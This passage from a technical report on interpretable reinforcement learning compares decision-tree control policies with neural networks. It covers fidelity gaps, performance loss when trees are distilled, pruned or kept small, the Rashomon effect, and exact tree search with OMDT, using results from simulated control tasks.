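Marton and colleagues compared how much each method lost between the policy it trained and the policy it deployed. They trained each kind of policy five times on five control tasks, and reported the difference as Cohen's d:

d = (average return before − average return after) / typical spread of the returns

By convention, a value above 0.8 is a large effect. A negative value means that the deployed policy did better.

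| Policy | Change before deployment | Average Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL tree | None | −0.019 |
| Distilled tree, depth 5 | Network copied into a tree | 3.449 |
| Distilled tree, depth 8 | Network copied into a tree | 2.527 |
| Hardened soft tree | Soft tests made hard | 3.126 |
| Neural network | None | 0.306 |
| Soft tree, left soft | None | 0.040 |

The contrast appears on individual tasks as well as in the average. On LunarLander, the network scored 256 and the depth-5 tree copied from it scored −197. On Pendulum, where the agent has to swing a rod upright and every score is negative, the network scored −169 and the tree −1,251. The team fitted these trees to only 25 recorded episodes per network, but trees from VIPER did about as badly on LunarLander, so a weak copying method alone doesn't explain the loss.

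SYMPOL's average of −0.019 is less informative than it looks because it combines five results, ranging from −1.035 on MountainCar to 0.468 on Pendulum, whose positive and negative values nearly cancel. SYMPOL involves no conversion, so none of these results can be a conversion loss. They reflect differences between the validation runs that supplied the "before" scores and the test runs that supplied the "after" scores. On LunarLander, for example, SYMPOL's average score fell from −9 in validation to −57 in testing with the same kind of tree. The plain network, also unconverted, shows an effect of 1.195 on Pendulum. A value near 0.3 is therefore within the noise of this comparison, while one near 3 is well outside it.

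Cohen's d also ranks losses poorly, because it divides by the spread. On LunarLander, the depth-8 tree lost 406 points and the depth-5 tree lost 453, yet the depth-8 tree had the larger effect size, 8.155 against 4.776. On MountainCar, the depth-5 tree beat the network by two points, 97 to 95, and the effect size was −2.011. An engineer choosing a controller would learn more from the returns.

More importantly, none of these numbers measures a fidelity gap. Marton and colleagues argue that because distillation loses information, people reading a distilled tree cannot be sure that they are interpreting the policy. That is right if the network is the deployed policy. Someone who studied the depth-5 tree to understand the LunarLander network would be studying a policy that usually fails to understand one that usually lands. If the engineers deploy the tree instead, its rules are the policy,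 and a reader can see exactly what it does, even though it performs badly.

If a company trains a tree directly with SYMPOL, finds that a network earns a higher return, and deploys the network with the tree as its explanation, the fidelity gap reappears. The gap may be wider than with distillation, since the tree wasn't trained to agree with that network. Marton's doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), describes the method as "interpretable reinforcement learning without information loss", which is accurate about return.

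### What a faithful tree leaves unexplained

A tree that is faithful by definition can still be hard to understand. Dhebar and colleagues found a policy for the cart-and-pole task that has a single test and never failed in their trials. After some rearranging, it pushes the cart left whenever

2.39 ≤ x₀/x₂² + 3.50/x₃² ≤ 5.06

and right otherwise. Here x₀, x₂ and x₃ are rescaled versions of the cart's position, the pole's angle and its angular velocity. Anyone with a calculator can work out the action, so the policy is simulatable. But few people could say what a position divided by the square of an angle means. Dhebar and colleagues make sense of the rule by checking extreme cases, such as a pole falling hard to the left, which leaves most of the ordinary cases unexplained.

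Even when every feature is clear, a tree doesn't show why training produced its tests. Marton and colleagues print a 59-node tree for the same task. Its upper tests use the pole's angle and angular velocity, as one would expect, but many of the lower ones use the cart's position, which the researchers say a perfect solution doesn't need. Those tests may guard against a rare danger, or they may be left over from early training because they never did enough harm to be removed, and the tree looks the same in either case. The training algorithm chose between tests largely by using estimates from the critic, a neural network that the engineers then discard. To find out why the tree brakes at 12 metres and not at 15, an investigator would have to look at the training data, the reward and the discarded critic.

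As with the looping tree in the grid world, people need to know the environment to see what a tree will do over time. One of SYMPOL's trees for MountainCar has a simple main rule, which is to push left when the car is moving left and right when it is moving right. A reader who has pushed a child on a swing can see that each push adds speed, so the car will climb higher each time until it reaches the top. The tree doesn't include hills or momentum, so a reader without that background would see only that the car keeps reversing.

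Even with such knowledge, a tree's behaviour over time is sometimes hard to predict. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) distilled a network that balances a pendulum into a tree. The tree succeeded in all 50 test episodes of 1,000 steps each. But the network had adjusted its force smoothly, while the tree switched rapidly between a few fixed levels. Each leaf can hold only one level, so when the pendulum is close to a threshold, a tiny movement makes the force jump. On a real machine, such switching could wear out a motor or gearbox. The success rate didn't reveal the switching, which became obvious only when the researchers plotted the force over time. SYMPOL's trees for continuous actions also have one fixed level per leaf, so they could behave the same way.

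*Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (2021) looks ahead with a different kind of tree, which branches over future time steps instead of features. Starting from the present state, it simulates what the controller will probably do next and what may follow, and estimates how likely each course is. The method works for any controller, so it could be used on a readable tree as well as a network. But it keeps only some of the possible actions at each step, which makes it an approximation with its own fidelity gap. A team that deploys a faithful tree may therefore still rely on a post-hoc explanation to see what the tree's decisions could lead to.

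### Policies that act alike and compute differently

So far, this report has measured the fidelity gap by comparing actions. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) shows why even a perfect match on actions may not be enough. It defines a Rashomon set more strictly than Rudin does for prediction, because the policies must behave identically but differ internally.

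The task is a small simulated taxi service in which a taxi must pick up and deliver passengers without running out of fuel. The team computed an optimal policy for completing five jobs, recorded its action in every state, and trained 100 neural networks on these records to copy it. The networks differed only in the random numbers used to start and run the training.

The team compared the networks with a model checker, a program that works through every state a policy can reach and every chance event that can follow. It found that 82 of the 100 networks behaved identically and always completed the five jobs. Watching the networks drive would not have proved that any two behaved identically, because new passengers appear at random and a difference might show up only in a rare episode.

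The researchers then calculated how sensitive each network was to each input, and the rankings differed. Some of the 82 networks were more sensitive to the fuel level than to the taxi's horizontal position, and others were the reverse. This alone is weak evidence, since saliency scores can mislead, as Atrey and her co-authors found with Atari games. So the team tested five networks with different rankings on more jobs than they had trained for. The table gives the probability that each network completes all the jobs.

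| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

With nine or ten jobs, all five always failed. The networks had matched in every state they could reach with five jobs, but had learned different rules for other states.

This complicates explaining a network with a surrogate. If a surrogate tree matched network 2 in every state that the five-job task can produce, no test within that task would find a fidelity gap. The tree would match network 3 equally well. But with seven jobs, one network always succeeds and the other always fails, so the tree would be wrong about at least one of them. The match would show that the tree and the network act alike under the conditions tested, but not whether they do so for the same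 reasons.

Gross and colleagues also used the differences to build a looser policy, which allows any action chosen by at least one of the five networks. The allowed actions still included a way to complete all ten jobs, and the model checker had to examine only 6,209 states to find it, compared with 72,064 for the full task. A simple majority vote among the five networks failed from eight jobs onwards.

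The argument also applies to trees, although all the policies in this experiment were neural networks. Two SYMPOL runs could produce trees that act alike throughout training but differ in branches that no training state reached. This difference would be easier to find than in neural networks, because the branches are written out. A program can compare the two trees region by region, and a person who knows that the taxi will soon have seven jobs can trace what the tree would do on the seventh before the taxi goes out.

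## How much performance a small tree gives up

A readable tree is of little use if it controls the machine badly. Rudin's fifth premise was that readable models need not perform worse, but her evidence came from prediction. For control, the evidence is a theory borrowed from prediction, a theorem about mazes, and measurements on simulated tasks.

### Noise and the number of good models

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that when many quite different models fit the same data about equally well, a simple model is probably among them, so simplicity rarely requires giving up accuracy in such cases. The statistician Leo Breiman called this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect in a 2001 paper. In the same paper, he used the term "Occam dilemma" for the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy that many researchers assume.

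Her argument starts by arranging all the models of some complicated kind, such as high-degree polynomials, so that similar models lie close together. If the good models fill a large enough region, it contains whole balls of neighbouring models. Lower-degree polynomials can often approximate the complicated ones closely, so each ball is likely to contain a simpler model, which is good because every model in the ball is good.

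The region is large because the data are noisy. Two patients with identical records may fare differently, which makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample. Complicated models then do worse on new data, so analysts search only a simpler kind of model, where a larger share look about equally good. The theory therefore requires enough noise and a simple kind of model flexible enough to approximate the complicated kind.

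Rudin sees Bruce Hoadley's reply to Breiman as early confirmation. Hoadley designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, and his models with 27 to 36 inputs all performed equally well on test data. His readable scorecard also slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman thought this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm for noisy data.

She adds that the Rashomon effect may be weaker in problems without noise, meaning those where the inputs fully determine the answer. Predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan is a noisy problem, but very complex neural networks dominate on noise-free ones, such as detecting whether a photograph contains a chair.

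### Which kind of problem control is

Rudin's definition of noise concerns the answer a model has to give, which for a policy is the best action. An action's results may be uncertain, as when a car skids or a patient absorbs less of a drug than expected. But the value of an action is already an average over everything that might happen next. So in an MDP with fixed probabilities, the best action in a state is as definite as the chair in the photograph, however random the transitions are. A simple policy has more ways to perform well when several actions are equally good or nearly so.

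In the two-by-two grid world, "right" and "down" are equally good from the top-left cell, and all four actions are equally good in the goal cell. The other two cells have one best action each, so 2 × 4 = 8 of the 256 possible policies are optimal. Two of these eight fit into a tree with one test: "right if x ≤ 1, otherwise down" and "right if y ≤ 1, otherwise down".

Now suppose that one move in five fails and leaves the agent where it was. The transitions are random, but the same eight policies are optimal, so the smallest perfect tree does not change. Suppose instead that every move works, but only "left" earns the reward in the goal cell. This reduces the number of optimal policies from eight to two, and both use three different actions, so the smallest perfect tree needs a second test.

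Random transitions can also remove ambiguity. If two routes are equally short but only one runs beside a hole, a slippery floor makes that route worse.

A standard identity shows how much a policy π loses through imperfect choices:

J(π*) − J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, π(sₜ)) ) ]

Here π* is an optimal policy, V* and Q* are its value functions, and the average is over the states that π visits. Each term is the value lost by one action. If most states have several actions that lose little value, many policies keep this sum small, and one of them may be a small tree. Good estimates of Q* could therefore provide a rough version of the test that Rudin and colleagues called for in 2021 to tell in advance whether a simple policy exists.

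Noise does enter during learning, because the algorithm learns only from the returns of particular episodes. If these typically vary by 100 points, an average over 25 episodes is uncertain by about 20 points, and policies that differ by less than that are hard to tell apart. A team with a simulator can remove most of this uncertainty by running millions of episodes, but a hospital choosing a treatment policy from a few thousand patient records cannot. The records may also omit something important, such as whether a patient has eaten, so patients who look identical may need different doses. Rudin's theory therefore supports simple policies more strongly in medicine than in simulated robotics, where researchers have run many more experiments.

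The taxi experiment by Gross and colleagues does not establish how much performance a small tree gives up, because it compared only policies that behave identically. A small tree is more likely to be found among optimal policies that take different routes and actions.

### An optimal tree for every maze

For one family of control problems, a readable policy can provably cost nothing. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, consider an infinite grid in d dimensions, with a goal and k box-shaped obstacles whose sides are parallel to the axes. At each step the agent moves one unit along one axis, at a cost of 1. They prove that every such maze has an optimal policy in the form of a decision tree of depth

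O(log k + 2^d)

where O means "at most proportional to". In two or three dimensions the second term is a small constant, so doubling the number of obstacles adds only a few tests.

In two dimensions, the proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Extend every side of every obstacle into a line across the whole maze, and draw a horizontal and a vertical line through the goal. This gives at most 2k + 1 lines in each direction. They divide the maze into rectangles, and the points where they cross are the "corners".
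2. No obstacle begins or ends inside a rectangle, so each rectangle is either completely free or completely blocked. In a free one, the agent can go straight to any corner, first along one axis and then along the other.
3. Take any shortest route to the goal and find the point where it enters its last rectangle. From there, the agent could go to a corner of that rectangle and then to the goal at the same cost, because all routes that never double back are equally long. Working backwards in this way turns the whole route into one that runs from corner to corner.
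4. Only the corners now matter, and there are at most (2k + 1)² of them. A standard shortest-path algorithm calculates the distance V(c) from each corner c to the goal.
5. The tree first finds the agent's rectangle by binary search, which halves the remaining lines with each test. It then compares the rectangle's corners and sends the agent towards the one with the lowest d(s, c) + V(c), where d(s, c) is the distance from the agent's state s to the corner.

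With 100 obstacles, there are up to 201 lines in each direction. Locating the agent takes eight comparisons along each axis, if each comparison can come out as less, equal or greater. Choosing among four corners takes three more, so the tree needs at most 19 comparisons per decision.

The second term grows quickly because a box in d dimensions has 2^d corners. The tree may have to make 1,023 comparisons between corners in ten dimensions, and 131,071 in 17, the number of state features in half-cheetah. The guarantee is therefore useful only when there are few dimensions, or when the starting state has few non-zero coordinates, a case with a smaller proven bound.

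The tests that compare corners are linear functions of the state, and some combine several features. Suppose a rectangle runs from (0, 0) to (10, 10). Its lower-left corner is 12 steps from the goal, and its upper-right corner is 8 steps away. From a point (x, y), the route through the lower-left corner takes x + y + 12 steps, and the route through the upper-right corner takes (10 − x) + (10 − y) + 8. The first route is at least as short if x + y ≤ 8, which is an oblique test because it combines x and y.

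Kohler and colleagues object that Mansour and her co-authors treat such trees as interpretable without checking that they are. The objection is weak for the individual tests, since each one determines which of two corners lies on the shorter route, but it is stronger for the whole tree. The theorem limits only the depth, and this construction may need a separate branch for each rectangle. With 100 obstacles there can be about 40,000 rectangles, so a person could follow one decision but could not read the entire policy.

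The proof also depends on having many equally short routes to choose from. An empty 10-by-10 square has 184,756 shortest routes between opposite corners, and the proof chooses one that turns at a corner. If crossing some ground carried a larger penalty, many of these routes would no longer tie. Mansour and colleagues extend the theorem to mazes where every move fails with the same fixed probability, since this slows the agent equally everywhere and leaves the best policy unchanged. They leave other kinds of noise as an open problem.

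They suggest that mazes can also represent warehouse robots, or drug dosing, with the maximum safe dose as an obstacle. The warehouse comparison is fairly close, but the dosing one is looser because a patient's response to a drug varies with the dose and the patient's condition.

### Returns of small trees and networks

Outside mazes, researchers have to measure the cost. Marton and colleagues compared trees trained directly with SYMPOL to neural networks on five control tasks.

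| Task | Tree | Network | Average nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 39 |
| MountainCar (continuous) | 94 | 95 | 23 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −72 | 79 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −191 | 56 |
| LunarLander | −57 | 241 | 55 |

Each return is an average over 25 test episodes, five from each of five training runs, so one failed run can shift the average considerably.

The trees lost little or no performance on the first three tasks. The loss on LunarLander was severe, since the usual threshold for solving the task is 200. The 132-point gap on Pendulum is harder to interpret. A policy loses about 9.9 points for every step the pendulum hangs straight down, so the tree could be swinging it upright about 13 steps later than the network does. The tree could also usually match the network but fail completely in about three of the 25 episodes. An engineer might accept the delay but would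 reject a tree that fails that often.

The team also used five tasks in which an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal. On four of them, the tree and the network scored within 0.012 of each other, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. On the fifth, LavaGap-7, where the agent has to find a gap in a strip of lava, the tree scored 0.953 and the network 0.760. The network's score is an average over five trained networks, and it would come out at about 0.760 if four of them did about as well as the tree and the fifth never reached the goal.

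Marton and colleagues think trees suit categorical tasks like these better than physical ones. On the grid, the inputs describe which object occupies a nearby square, and yes/no tests fit this well. In a landing task, the right action may depend on a combination of tilt and spin, and an axis-aligned tree has to approximate the resulting slanted boundary with a staircase of separate tests.

Panda and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. They report that their oblique trees match networks on tasks with discrete actions, including some with up to 32 inputs, and clearly outperform other trees. However, they also used a different training method, so their results do not isolate the effect of the oblique tests.

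### How return changes as a tree shrinks

Testing one tree per task shows the performance loss at only one tree size. Kohler and colleagues compared many sizes by distilling published expert networks for 16 tasks into about 40,000 simpler policies. The policies were linear formulas, ordinary and oblique trees with settings from 4 to 128 nodes, and very small neural networks. They then ran the best policy of each kind for 100 new episodes.

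No single kind of policy gave the best balance of return and readability on every task. A small network did best on LunarLander, and a tree did best on Pong. On Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 state features, none of the policies reached the threshold for solving the task. The number of state features was the best predictor of how complicated a good policy had to be, although 16 tasks are too few to rank the predictors reliably.

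Simplifying a policy did not always lower its return. On LunarLander, policies could be simplified up to a point without losing return. On Pong, some simplicity was necessary to solve the game. The researchers suggest that simplicity can act as regularisation, stopping a policy from fitting chance patterns in its training data.

However, a small tree can pass the threshold for "solving" a task and still score far below its network, and whether it passes can depend on who set the threshold. For half-cheetah, Kohler and colleagues set the threshold at 3,000. The tree that Ringer and Tokic distilled would easily pass with its score of 5,023, even though it gave up 44% of its network's return. On Pendulum, the two teams use thresholds of −400 and −200, and SYMPOL's score of −323 passes only the first. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the thresholds are 2,000 and 1,500. Ringer and Tokic's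 tree scored 1,815, which passes only the second, while its network scored 3,917.

Ringer and Tokic took a different approach and cut large trees down step by step. They began with distilled trees of up to 1,024 leaves. At that size, the trees came within two points of their networks on Acrobot, Swimmer and both versions of MountainCar. Their best pruning method then works as follows:

1. Run the tree and count how often it visits each node.
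2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes, and merge neighbouring leaves that choose the same action.
3. Run the smaller tree. If its average return is above a minimum, keep it. Otherwise, split the batch in half and try each half separately.
4. Continue until no more nodes can go without the return falling below the minimum.

The minimum depends on the previous tree's return, so small losses can add up, but the minimum never falls below a fixed value. The table shows some of the steps for LunarLander with continuous engine controls.

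| Leaves | Average return | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

Removing 97% of the leaves lowered the return by only 30 points, or 13%. The tree with 32 leaves also did better than trees with nearly four times as many. Some of this is probably luck, because returns varied widely between episodes and the best of many similar trees is likely to have had an easy test. Even so, the result suggests that size alone does not explain SYMPOL's score of −57. SYMPOL's LunarLander trees averaged about 28 leaves, although they controlled the engines differently.

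On most tasks, return held up under pruning until a fairly clear point and then fell sharply. An engineer who has the whole sequence of trees can choose one from just before the fall. In a few cases, such as Acrobot, pruning raised the return for a while, which the researchers think could be due to overfitting in the original tree.

Pruning by visit counts is risky in high-stakes control, because a branch that handles an emergency may be one of the least visited. Ringer and Tokic check the return after each cut because some rarely visited nodes are crucial. But an average over test episodes will not protect a branch that matters once in 10,000 episodes. Engineers would have to exempt such branches from pruning or verify the final tree separately.

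### Comparing trees with the optimum

Most of these comparisons measure a tree against a particular network, so the results depend on how good that network was, as conversion loss does. On LavaGap-7 the tree outperformed the network by 0.193, so the network must have been at least that far below the optimum.

Changing the training algorithm can reverse the result. Marton and colleagues repeated their experiments with A2C, an older and less stable algorithm than PPO. On MountainCar, the A2C tree scored 58 and the A2C network scored 0, but the same tree was 37 points behind the PPO network, which scored 95.

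The highest possible score on CartPole is 500, so the trees that reached it gave up nothing. On LunarLander and half-cheetah the optimum is unknown. SYMPOL's trees scored an average of 298 points below the network on LunarLander, and the best policy is at least as good as the network, so they gave up at least that much on average. This gap does not show how much small trees in general have to give up, because a better tree of the same size may exist.

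Vos and Verwer used 13 tasks small enough to solve exactly. They scored policies on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is optimal, and searched for the best tree of depth 3, which has at most eight leaves. On eight tasks, the tree scored 0.92 or more. For seven of these, they proved that no better tree of that depth exists. Five of the seven trees were optimal to two decimal places, including those for blackjack and for managing a company's stock. The other two, for small frozen lakes where the agent slips, scored 0.96 and 0.95, and their shortfall comes from the depth limit rather than from a failure to find the best tree.

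On the remaining five tasks, the trees scored between 0.43 and 0.70, but the search ran out of time, so these scores may understate what a small tree can do. For tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, the search found a tree that scored 0.43, while a distilled tree of the same depth scored 0.80. Xiong and colleagues later searched for trees of depth 3 on nine tasks, allowing an hour for each. On a task based on the FireWire communication protocol, the earlier search method reached 0.05 in an hour, while theirs reached 0.64 after starting from a tree that the earlier method had found in five minutes. Most of the apparent loss in performance on that task therefore came from failing to find a good small tree. Some of their other scores were still close to zero, and an hour's search cannot show whether better trees exist.

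In these exact results, random transitions are a poor guide to how much performance a small tree gives up. Blackjack is random, and a tree of depth 3 plays it optimally. The frozen lakes are also random, but the score falls from 0.96 on the smallest to 0.68 on the largest. Ambiguity about the right action makes a good small tree more likely, but it isn't necessary. In a task called "xor", each state has only one right action, and a small tree is still optimal because the rule is simple.

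Good performance therefore does not always require a complicated policy, in control or in prediction. The weaker claim that some tasks require one is harder to dismiss. Mansour and colleagues acknowledge that the only strong policies known for Go, chess and Atari are unreadable, although readable ones may exist. Measurements on simulated robots also support the weaker claim so far. On half-cheetah and Walker2d, even trees with up to 1,024 leaves, far too many for a person to read, earned at most a little more than half of their networks' return. But both trees came from distillation, which can miss a better tree of the same size.

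## Whether the shortfall comes from trees or from how they are trained

If a good small tree exists for half-cheetah and distillation missed it, the lost return is a training shortfall that better algorithms or more computing time could recover. If no such tree exists, the loss comes from the limits of small trees, and no training method can remove it. Rudin's proposed rule depends on the same distinction, since it would bar a black box only where an interpretable model performs equally well. A team that has to deploy a controller this year loses the return either way, but it needs to know the cause to decide whether to keep searching, allow a larger tree or go back to the network.

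### Building a tree by asking questions

Topin and colleagues enlarge the original problem so that ordinary reinforcement learning produces a tree. The agent observes only a range for each feature, and added actions let it test a feature against a threshold. In the two-by-two grid world, the ranges of x and y both start at 0 to 2. The agent can move, or it can test whether x ≤ 1 or whether y ≤ 1. If it tests x in the top-left cell, the range of x narrows to between 0 and 1. Once it moves, the ranges reset and it has to test again. Each test action corresponds to a test in a tree and each move to a leaf. A policy that always tests x, then moves right if x ≤ 1 and down otherwise, is the optimal one-test tree.

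This works only if the agent's choices ignore its actual position. An agent that could see x and y would have no reason to query them, so there would be no tree to extract. Kohler and colleagues point out that the task is therefore a partially observable MDP, a problem with hidden information. Agents usually handle hidden information by remembering earlier observations. A tree cannot do this because it restarts from its root at every step, so the agent needs a fixed rule that depends only on the current ranges.

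Such a rule is hard to learn. Before the agent asks a question, all four cells look the same to it, so the value of going right is an average over the cells, weighted by how often the agent is in each. These weights change whenever the policy changes, so correcting one value can make the others wrong. The agent also stays in the goal cell once it arrives, so most of its experience may come from the one place where asking is pointless.

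The best rule may be random. In Kohler and colleagues' version, each question takes a time step and earns a fixed reward, ζ. With ζ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the one-test tree earns 73.9, compared with 49.75 for always going right and 50 for asking questions forever. Tossing a coin between "right" and "down" earns about 98.5, because the agent soon reaches the goal and spends no time on questions. The researchers want a deterministic tree because nobody has settled how to interpret a random one. An algorithm that searches among random policies may therefore move away from the tree they want.

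Finding the best fixed rule is also NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a manageable time as the problem grows. Kohler and colleagues take this from a 1994 result about hidden-information problems in general, which does not by itself show that the special case of building a tree is hard. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding the best tree of a fixed shape is NP-hard even with a complete description of the environment.

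NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it cannot explain a failure on four cells. With two possible questions, the agent can be in nine states of knowledge and has six actions in each. There are therefore 6⁹, or about ten million, fixed rules, few enough that a computer could try them all.

### What Q-learning found on four cells

Kohler and colleagues first trained six algorithms on the grid world, running each one 100 times at each of 100 values of ζ between 0 and 1. None of them found the one-test tree often. The most common result was a tree with no test, which repeats one action forever.

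They then fixed ζ at 0.5 and compared three tasks: the ordinary grid world, where the agent sees its position and no tree is required, the enlarged problem with the position still visible, and the enlarged problem with the position hidden. They ran Q-learning ten times with each of 192 combinations of settings, for a million steps per run. It found the best policy in about 50% of runs on both tasks where the position was visible. With the position hidden, it found the optimal one-test tree in about 3%. The extra actions and ranges therefore don't explain why the task is hard.

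Their control experiment keeps the questions but removes the difficulty caused by hidden information. The agent labels four data points, and the next point is random whatever label it chose. After a yes to "x ≤ 1", the hidden point is equally likely to be either of the two on that side, regardless of the policy. The averages therefore no longer shift during training, and the problem becomes an ordinary MDP, as *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (2023) had already shown for supervised learning. Q-learning and two other standard algorithms then consistently found the optimal one-test tree. This helps explain why training a tree directly is difficult in control, even though it is routine in prediction.

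The control is imperfect because labelling also has no delayed rewards. Delay alone cannot explain the drop to 3%, because Q-learning did much better in the ordinary grid world, which does have delayed rewards. Delay combined with hidden information might explain it.

The 3% is an average over many settings, some of them evidently poor, since half the runs failed even on the ordinary four-cell task. The researchers also tested a variant of Q-learning that uses the agent's true position during training but not in the final policy, much as Topin and colleagues had done. With the best of 768 settings, this variant found the tree in all ten runs. A setting that works half the time has about a one in 1,000 chance of ten straight successes, so with 768 settings tried, luck may have played a part. But the result suggests that the method can find the tree, though it is unreliable and hard to tune.

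A larger test supports the same conclusion. Topin and colleagues reported average scores of 198.7 to 200 out of 200 on the cart-and-pole task, with trees at most two tests deep. When Kohler and colleagues repeated the experiment, the best version averaged 139. Its best single tree scored about 175, while its most common tree repeated one action and scored 12. A typical tree copied from a network scored 185, and the best one scored 200. The original paper did not describe how it limited tree depth, so the repetition may differ in ways that matter.

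They did not repeat the experiment that most favours the direct method. In that experiment, an agent drives 50 units along a three-lane road and loses 5 points for every pothole it hits. One lane has no potholes but gives 10% less reward, so staying in it earns 45 points out of a possible 50. A tree too shallow to keep track of the potholes should use this lane. Topin and colleagues found that their shallow trees did, while VIPER's, which were trained to copy a teacher that dodged the potholes, scored worse.

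### Direct methods that hide nothing

Kohler and colleagues think further work on overcoming the hidden information is a bad direction, and advise researchers to use imitation or trees of fixed shape instead. They argue that imitation already works well in practice. They add that the question-asking method also requires choosing which questions to offer and what reward to attach to them, and neither choice is obvious.

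The advice still allows for much direct training. In SYMPOL and in the soft trees of Silva and colleagues, the designer fixes the tree's shape in advance, and the algorithm adjusts all the tests together. The policy receives the full state at every step, so the hidden-information result does not apply to these methods. However, a tree that is too small cannot represent a good policy, one that is too large needs pruning, and training may need stabilising measures such as SYMPOL's growing batches. The NP-hardness result for trees of fixed shape still applies, so these methods can also settle on a poor tree.

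A perfect tree with one test exists for the grid world, so every failure there came from training and is not evidence against trees as controllers. The experiment shows that a learning algorithm can miss a very simple, readable policy even when using that policy would not reduce the return.

### An optimal teacher that makes a poor tree

Imitation can also fail to find this tree. Kohler and colleagues trained a teacher on the ordinary grid world with Q-learning for 10,000 steps, then used DAgger and VIPER to copy it into a tree with at most one test. They repeated this 100 times, varying only whether the teacher chose between actions of equal value by taking the first on the list or by picking at random.

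The teacher learned an optimal policy under both tie-breaking rules. When it broke ties by taking the first action on the list, it usually went left in the goal cell, like the expert in the earlier example, and no tree with one test can copy that policy exactly. DAgger and VIPER found the optimal tree less often from this teacher than from the one that broke ties at random. VIPER almost always found it with random tie-breaking. The tie-breaking rule can therefore determine whether the student succeeds, even though it doesn't affect the teacher's return.

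In principle, VIPER's weights should prevent this by leaving the goal cell out of the training data. But the weights come from learned values, which may still differ slightly between actions in that cell, and the agent spends most of each episode there. The many goal-cell examples with small weights probably outweighed the few examples with large ones.

The effect also occurs outside toy problems. Andriushchenko and colleagues report tasks in which a tree two tests deep can represent an optimal policy, but a tree five tests deep cannot represent the optimal policy that a standard solver computes. Someone who copied the solver's policy exactly would wrongly conclude that the task needs a large tree.

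### Measuring the two losses separately

To tell how much of the shortfall comes from trees themselves and how much from training, researchers need to know the best tree of a given size. Vos and Verwer compute it with OMDT (Optimal MDP Decision Trees), which treats the choice of tree as one large optimisation problem. Some of the unknowns specify the feature and threshold each test uses and the action each leaf takes. The others represent how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the return is a weighted sum of these frequencies. Constraints keep the frequencies consistent with the environment's probabilities and allow an action only where the tree chooses it.

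A general-purpose solver then improves the tree while calculating an upper limit on the reward any tree of that size could achieve. Training by trial and error never provides such a limit. When the tree's reward reaches the limit, the solver has proved that no tree of that size can do better.

Vos and Verwer compared these trees with VIPER's, and gave VIPER a perfect teacher so that any shortfall could not come from a weak network. The table shows cases in which the solver finished its proof. A random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1. The last two columns are calculated by subtraction.

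| Task | Depth | Best tree | VIPER's tree | Representation cost | VIPER's training shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 3 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3D navigation | 2 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| 3D navigation | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
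| Xor | 2 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.87 |

Trees lose performance both because their size is limited and because of how they are trained, and which loss is larger depends on the task and the size of the tree. In 3D navigation, a robot crosses a block of 125 cells, each of which may make it disappear. Even the best tree two tests deep is nearly useless there, but the best tree three tests deep performs as well as the optimal policy. That tree has seven tests, whereas a tree that copies the solver's optimal policy exactly has 68. On the frozen lake, the loss from limiting the tree's size falls steadily as the tree grows, while VIPER's shortfall rises until the tree is large enough to copy the teacher well.

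At depth 3, OMDT's trees scored higher than VIPER's on eight of the 13 tasks, tied on three and scored lower on two. Vos and Verwer attribute the gap to imitation, because a tree trained to imitate a teacher wastes tests on states that only the teacher visits. Their best evidence comes from a frozen lake task with 144 cells. VIPER's tree used leaves for the right-hand side of the lake, which the teacher often crossed but an agent following the tree never reached, and it sent the agent into holes on the left. VIPER's tree scored 0.19, and OMDT's scored 0.68.

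That explanation does not fit the xor task, where VIPER did worst. Each state is a point on a square, and the right action depends on whether its two coordinates fall in the same half of their ranges. The next state is random whatever the agent does, so teacher and student face the same distribution of states, and a tree two tests deep can represent the teacher perfectly. The failure probably comes from CART, VIPER's tree-fitting algorithm, which adds one test at a time. A test on either coordinate is almost useless until the tree also tests the other. An imitator that fitted its trees by exact search should avoid this failure, so part of the shortfall blamed on imitation may be fairly easy to remove.

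### When the exact search runs out of time

OMDT can understate how well trees perform when its search is unfinished. The 13 tasks have between 16 and 2,424 states. Finding the best tree of depth 3 and proving it optimal took two seconds for the smallest task and 42 minutes for one with 101 states and 100 actions. On six tasks, the solver had no proof after two hours. Unfinished searches also explain why VIPER sometimes beat OMDT. In tic-tac-toe, OMDT scored 0.61 with trees of depth 2 and only 0.43 with trees of depth 3. Any tree of depth 2 can also serve as a tree of depth 3, so the drop must come from the search. VIPER found a tree of depth 3 that scored 0.80, so limiting the policy to that depth lowers the best possible score by at most 0.20.

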